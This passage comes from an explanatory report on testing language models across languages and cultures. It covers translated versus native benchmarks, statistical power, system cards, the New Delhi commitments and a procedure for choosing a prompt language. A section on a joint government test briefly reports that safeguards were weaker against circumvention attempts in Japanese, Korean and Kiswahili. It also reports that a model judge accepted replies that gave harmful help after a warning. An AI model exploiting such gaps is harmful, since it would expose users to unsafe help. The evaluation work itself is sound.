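| Content | Customs, services, local rules and everyday life, with some situations that don't mention the relevant custom | Results that apply only to trivia |
| Format | The same for all four groups, with the country named in both languages | Gaps caused by guessing or by a missing country cue |
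| Translation | By bilingual residents, with a second person answering both versions before seeing the official answer | Fluent translations that change the question |
| Selection | No removal of questions because models passed or failed them in one language | A gap created by the filter |
| Marking | Accepted answers collected separately in each language, and bilingual people marking a sample for meaning | A correct English answer missing from a translated list |
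| Access | A small public sample, with the rest private and partly replaced each year | Memorised answers |

Each country would have 1,600 questions in two languages, making 19,200 matched pairs across all countries. If writing, translating and checking took half an hour per pair, the full set would take 9,600 hours, or a year's work for five or six people. Judging answers and running the private test would add to this. The local questions written in English would be the hardest to staff. Many people in India and Kenya write English comfortably, but speakers of a small language who can do so may be hard to find.

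Because the English-written controls are shared, people would have to write only 14,800 different questions. Global PIQA has about twice as many, but they are spread over 136 language varieties, an average of 214 each. Writing that many for a dozen countries would be more than enough.

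## What the evidence permits in deployment

Nobody has built that dataset, so a bank that wants a chatbot for its Estonian customers next month has to decide without it whether to pass each message to the model in Estonian or translate it into English and translate the answer back. The bank also has to judge whether published test results, mostly from other countries, are any guide to how the model will do in Estonia.

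Studies of prompt language usually score the model's English answer as it stands, but an Estonian customer needs that answer in Estonian, and translating it can add errors. Researchers also try to remove translation errors because they want to measure the model. The bank should keep those errors in its own tests, since they will affect its customers. A three-point lead for English on carefully checked questions could disappear once an ordinary translation service translates both the questions and the answers.

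### Whether a translated test can replace a native one

Most published scores in smaller languages come from translated tests, so the bank needs to know their proxy validity, or how well they can stand in for scores on natively authored tests. *Gold vs. Translation*, by Thellmann and colleagues, measured this by comparing 29 models' scores on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages with their scores on MMLU translated by DeepL into the same language. The models ranged from under 1.7 billion to over 70 billion parameters.

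Kendall's tau measures how closely two tests agree in ranking models. It is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means that the tests agree on about 94% of pairs, and 0.51 means about 76%.

| Native test | Questions | Rank agreement | Top five models in common | Variation explained by adding translated MMLU | Evidence of added value |
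|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and professional exams | 545 | 0.89 | 5 | 12.8 points | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 0.88 | 5 | 2.4 points | Robust |
| Lithuanian part of INCLUDE | 534 | 0.87 | 5 | 7.6 points | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 3,600 | 0.85 | 4 | 4.1 points | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 0.82 | 3 | 0.9 points | Marginal |
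| Estonian part of INCLUDE | 224 | 0.72 | 3 | 5.9 points | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 1,292 | 0.51 | 3 | 3.5 points | None |

High rank agreement is easy to get when models differ this much in size. The 29 models fall into four size groups of seven or eight, and 315 of the 406 pairs contain models from different groups. If the larger model scored higher in all of those pairs on both tests, tau would be about 0.78 even if the order within each group were random. The tau of 0.82 for the Danish tests is therefore not much higher than choosing by size would give.

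The overlap in the top five can mislead in the same way. The largest group has seven models, so if both top fives come from that group, they must share at least three models.

Thellmann and colleagues therefore also tested whether the translated score adds anything to what a tester would already know. They predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on Belebele, a reading test in the same language, then added the translated MMLU score and measured how much more of the variation between models this explained. The gain was 12.8 percentage points for the Swedish exams and only 2.4 for the Estonian school exams. But size and Belebele score already explained 95.4% of the variation in the Estonian results, so the translated score accounted for about half of what was left.

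To count as robust, a gain had to meet three conditions:

- It was statistically significant across all 29 models.
- The translated score's coefficient stayed clearly above zero when the team redrew the set of models at random 5,000 times.
- It stayed significant whichever of the 17 model families they left out.

The Danish result lost significance without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models, and the smaller Estonian one without Qwen.

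These labels describe how strong the evidence is, so a "none" doesn't mean the translated test was useless. On SwedishFacts, the translated test explained another 3.5 points of variation, more than on the Estonian school exams, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 16.3. The other six gains remained significant when the team also controlled for each model's score on MMLU in English. For SwedishFacts, the coefficient was clearly positive under one method but not significant under the other (p = 0.092).

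Cultural content alone doesn't explain which tests a translation can replace. Nearly all the questions in the Danish tests and in SwedishFacts are culturally sensitive, yet rank agreement was 0.82 for the Danish tests and 0.51 for SwedishFacts. The SwedishFacts questions are about particular people and events in Sweden, which MMLU doesn't cover. Their open-ended format may also have lowered the agreement. Adding answer options to these questions and running the same models again would show how much the format matters.

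The bank could reasonably use a translated test to drop the weakest models from its list. Using it to choose between two strong models is riskier, especially if customers will ask about local institutions. Using only the culture-dependent questions in translated MMLU would hardly help, because the models ranked almost exactly the same on those questions as on the others (0.91 to 0.94), and most of the culture-dependent questions are about the United States.

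A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough, since two tests can rank the models in the same order even if scores on one are 20 points higher. It can't settle the choice between Estonian and English prompts either, because that requires comparing the same model's performance with each. The study covers only European languages that DeepL supports, so it provides little evidence about languages such as Telugu or Yorùbá.

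### What a small test can hide

Thellmann and colleagues compared both Estonian tests with the same translated MMLU. Agreement was 0.88 for the test with 1,614 questions and 0.72 for the one with 224. The tests cover different subjects, but the shorter one is also noisier. A model that gets 60% right on 224 questions has a margin of error of more than six points, enough to swap many neighbouring models in a ranking.

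Suppose the bank gives one model those 224 questions in Estonian and in English, along with 224 culture-agnostic questions. Assume that:

- changing the language changes the result on 25% of the questions in each set, as in the earlier margin-of-error formula
- the questions are independent of one another
- the true gaps are small

The last column below shows the smallest true culture effect that the test would detect 80% of the time (80% power).

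| Questions in each set | Margin on the language gap | Margin on the culture effect | Culture effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| 224 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,570 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

If the bank measures a language gap of −1 point on 224 questions, the true gap could be anywhere from 7.5 points in favor of English to 5.5 points in favor of Estonian. That result would not show that the language makes no difference.

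The earlier figure of about 800 questions for a five-point culture effect gives a margin of five points. That isn't enough to find such an effect reliably, because chance would push the measured value below the margin about half the time. The number needed for 80% power is:

**Questions in each set = 2 × share that change × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²**

With a share of 0.25 and an effect of 0.05, this comes to about 1,570. With the lowest share in INCLUDE-2.0, 16%, it comes to about 1,000, and with the highest, 37%, about 2,300.

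The bank only needs to measure the language gap to choose a prompt language. It can detect a five-point gap with 80% power using about 785 questions and no controls.

All these figures are optimistic. Questions from the same exam often test the same thing, so 224 of them may carry less information than 224 independent ones. Models can also answer differently from one run to the next. A company that tests 20 languages should expect about one "significant" gap by chance, even if the language never matters. If translation lowers every English score by four points, adding questions will narrow the margin of error but leave those scores four points too low.

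### Exams, countries and release dates

Even a large test may contain the wrong questions. The best-controlled data come from exams, while the bank's customers will ask why a payment failed or how to report a lost card. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that developers of a service that gives information about reproductive healthcare in Tagalog should test it on that subject and with the social barriers that people in the Philippines face. A general test of Tagalog would miss those barriers. They also point out that a health test translated from English may leave out what Indian users want to know about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most of the West.

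Results for a language may not carry over to another country where people speak it, as GPT-4.1's Arabic scores for Egypt and Morocco showed. The bank must also consider that one country can have several languages, since many people in Estonia speak Russian at home. The model may answer a Russian prompt as if the user were in Russia and describe Russian banking rules. Stating the country in the bank's standing instructions takes almost no effort and would help in either language.

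Published tests also lag behind the models. INCLUDE-2.0, one of the newest, tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. By early September 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Which language works better often depends on how strong the model is, so an old result in favour of English may no longer hold for a newer model, although it could still apply to a small one that the bank runs on its own computers.

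### What developers report by language

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% on Global MMLU across 42 languages and a score of 93.0% on MILU, a set of exam questions in ten Indian languages and English. The section on multilingual performance gives no separate score for any language, though Anthropic states elsewhere in the card that output quality varies by language.

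An average over so many languages can hide a serious weakness in one of them. If 41 of the languages averaged 95%, the other could be as low as 53% without changing the reported figure. MILU covers fewer languages, so its average can hide less, but ten could still average 94% while the eleventh was at 83%.

Fable 5.1 beat its predecessor by only 0.4 points on Global MMLU and 0.1 on MILU, so these averages hardly distinguish one recent model from another. Anthropic ran both tests at the highest effort setting, which lets the model reason at length. A bank that chooses a lower setting to save money can't assume it will get the same scores.

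The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come closer to real use. The main set contains difficult conversations representative of those people have with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reports results across categories of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes an earlier version of this set as covering multiple languages. A score that pools languages can't show whether a model is less safe in Estonian than in English. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use, because it chose conversations that its existing models handled badly.

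The most useful addition to either card would be a table showing, for each language, the number of questions, whether local people wrote them, and the model's scores on the same questions in the local language and in English. Developers already have part of this, since they need each language's score to calculate an average.

### The New Delhi commitments

Companies have promised to do more of this testing. On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, a group that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. One commitment concerns publishing data on how people use AI. The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", calls for making sure that AI systems are effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases" (quoted in Uppadhyay and colleagues).

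The commitments are voluntary, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the next AI summit as the deadline for the usage data but no deadline for the language tests. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, where they describe how they manage AI risks. The summary doesn't mention a minimum number of languages, a required score or a duty to publish results for each language.

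A company could therefore honour the commitment and still publish only an average. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the promise as a first step but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically, and to let outside researchers run tests without needing to be chosen by the company or fearing legal threats.

The Asia Group lists locally relevant evaluations that Anthropic is carrying out with three Indian partners, including Karya, which recruited writers for Samiksha. But most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). If a supplier has signed the commitments, the bank still has no assurance about Estonian, but it has a good reason to ask that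 supplier for its Estonian results.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have also begun testing models across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and elsewhere. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts, native speakers checked the translations, and people reviewed the replies.

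Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, including in Chinese and Japanese. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The safeguards were weakest against attempts to get around them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half the replies to such attempts were acceptable for at least one of the models.

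English didn't always score highest. On privacy, the best other language beat it by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. If 25% of results change, as assumed earlier, the margin of error for the 148 privacy prompts would be about 8 points. Picking the best of several languages also exaggerates the difference, so the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The exercise shows a serious risk in using a model as judge. The model's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu replies, rates at least as large as most of the differences between languages. Its most common mistake was to accept a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Because this mistake counts harmful replies as safe and varies by language, it could make an unsafe language look safe.

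Translation also caused problems here. One Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, a privacy question from a Japanese dataset that few Telugu speakers would ask. The reply mixed Telugu with English and digressed to the birthplace of an American actress. For Cantonese, the Canadian team translated prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the replies by the laws and circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts no longer tested what they were meant to, although the language hadn't changed.

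Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. Their results come from one run per language and few reviewers. The models were also old by the time the report came out, almost a year after the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) announced the exercise. The method is more useful to the bank than the scores, since the bank can have its own model's Estonian replies reviewed in the same way.

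Passing such a test wouldn't show that a model understands local customs. Choi and colleagues found that models good at resisting harmful requests don't always notice cultural problems. A model could refuse every request for help with a crime and still recommend chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where people associate them with death.

### A procedure for choosing

The published evidence is good enough to suggest a starting point. For a leading model and a language with plenty of text, the bank should start with the local language. For a small model in a language it handles badly, translating into English is the better first guess. A trial can then test that guess:

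1. Write down the country, the languages that customers use there, the kinds of request they make, and the smallest difference that would change the decision. For a five-point difference, plan on about 800 requests.
2. Collect real requests with customers' permission, or have a varied group of residents write them. Include minority languages, and analyse each one separately.
3. Run every request through the complete service both ways, directly and through English and back. Use the model, effort setting and search tools that customers will get, and state the country in both versions.
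4. Have bilingual residents mark the final answers blind for correctness, usefulness and manners, and record dangerous errors.
5. Compare the two routes on the requests where only one succeeded.
6. Repeat the trial when the model or the translation service changes, and before launching in another country.

The comparison in step 5 needs only two counts. Call the number of requests that only the direct route answered correctly *b*, the number that only the translated route did *c*, and the total *n*:

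**Difference = (b − c) ÷ n**

**Margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c) ÷ n**

In an invented trial with 800 requests, only the direct route succeeds on 120 and only the translated route succeeds on 80. The direct route leads by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.5, so the bank can be fairly confident that Estonian works better. If the counts were 105 and 95, the lead would be 1.3 points with the same margin, and the bank could not tell which route works better.

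In that case, prompting in the local language is the sensible default. It avoids two translations that can fail, gives faster responses, and keeps the politeness of the customer's own words. The exception is when it produces more dangerous errors, which should count for more than a small difference in average quality. Even if none of 800 test answers contains a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 270.

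The bank could also use both routes, for example by keeping questions about Estonian rules in Estonian and translating general ones. This makes sense only if the trial has enough requests of each kind. With 100 requests in a category, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and a rule based on so few may only reflect chance.

A service that expands to a new country needs a new trial there, even if the language stays the same. A first check with 100 local questions can catch a model that fails badly, such as one that gives a neighbouring country's rules, but it can't show that the service works as well there as in its original country.

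What the bank can tell its customers or a regulator depends on the kind of evidence it has:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| An average over many languages | The model does well on these exams across the languages as a group | It does well in Estonian |
| A translated test in the local language | One model is clearly stronger than another on widely taught subjects | The stronger model knows more about local life |
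| A native exam about one country | The model knows much of what that country's exams cover | It answers customers' questions well, or knows a neighbouring country |
| The same local questions in both languages | This model scores higher in one language on these questions | Culture causes the difference |
| Local questions and matched controls in both languages | The language gap changes when questions depend on local culture | The service should use the language that this effect favours |
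| A safety test translated from English | The safeguards held, or failed, on these prompts | The model notices local taboos |
| A blind trial of the complete service | One route works better for these customers and this model | The same route will work better in another country or after a model update |
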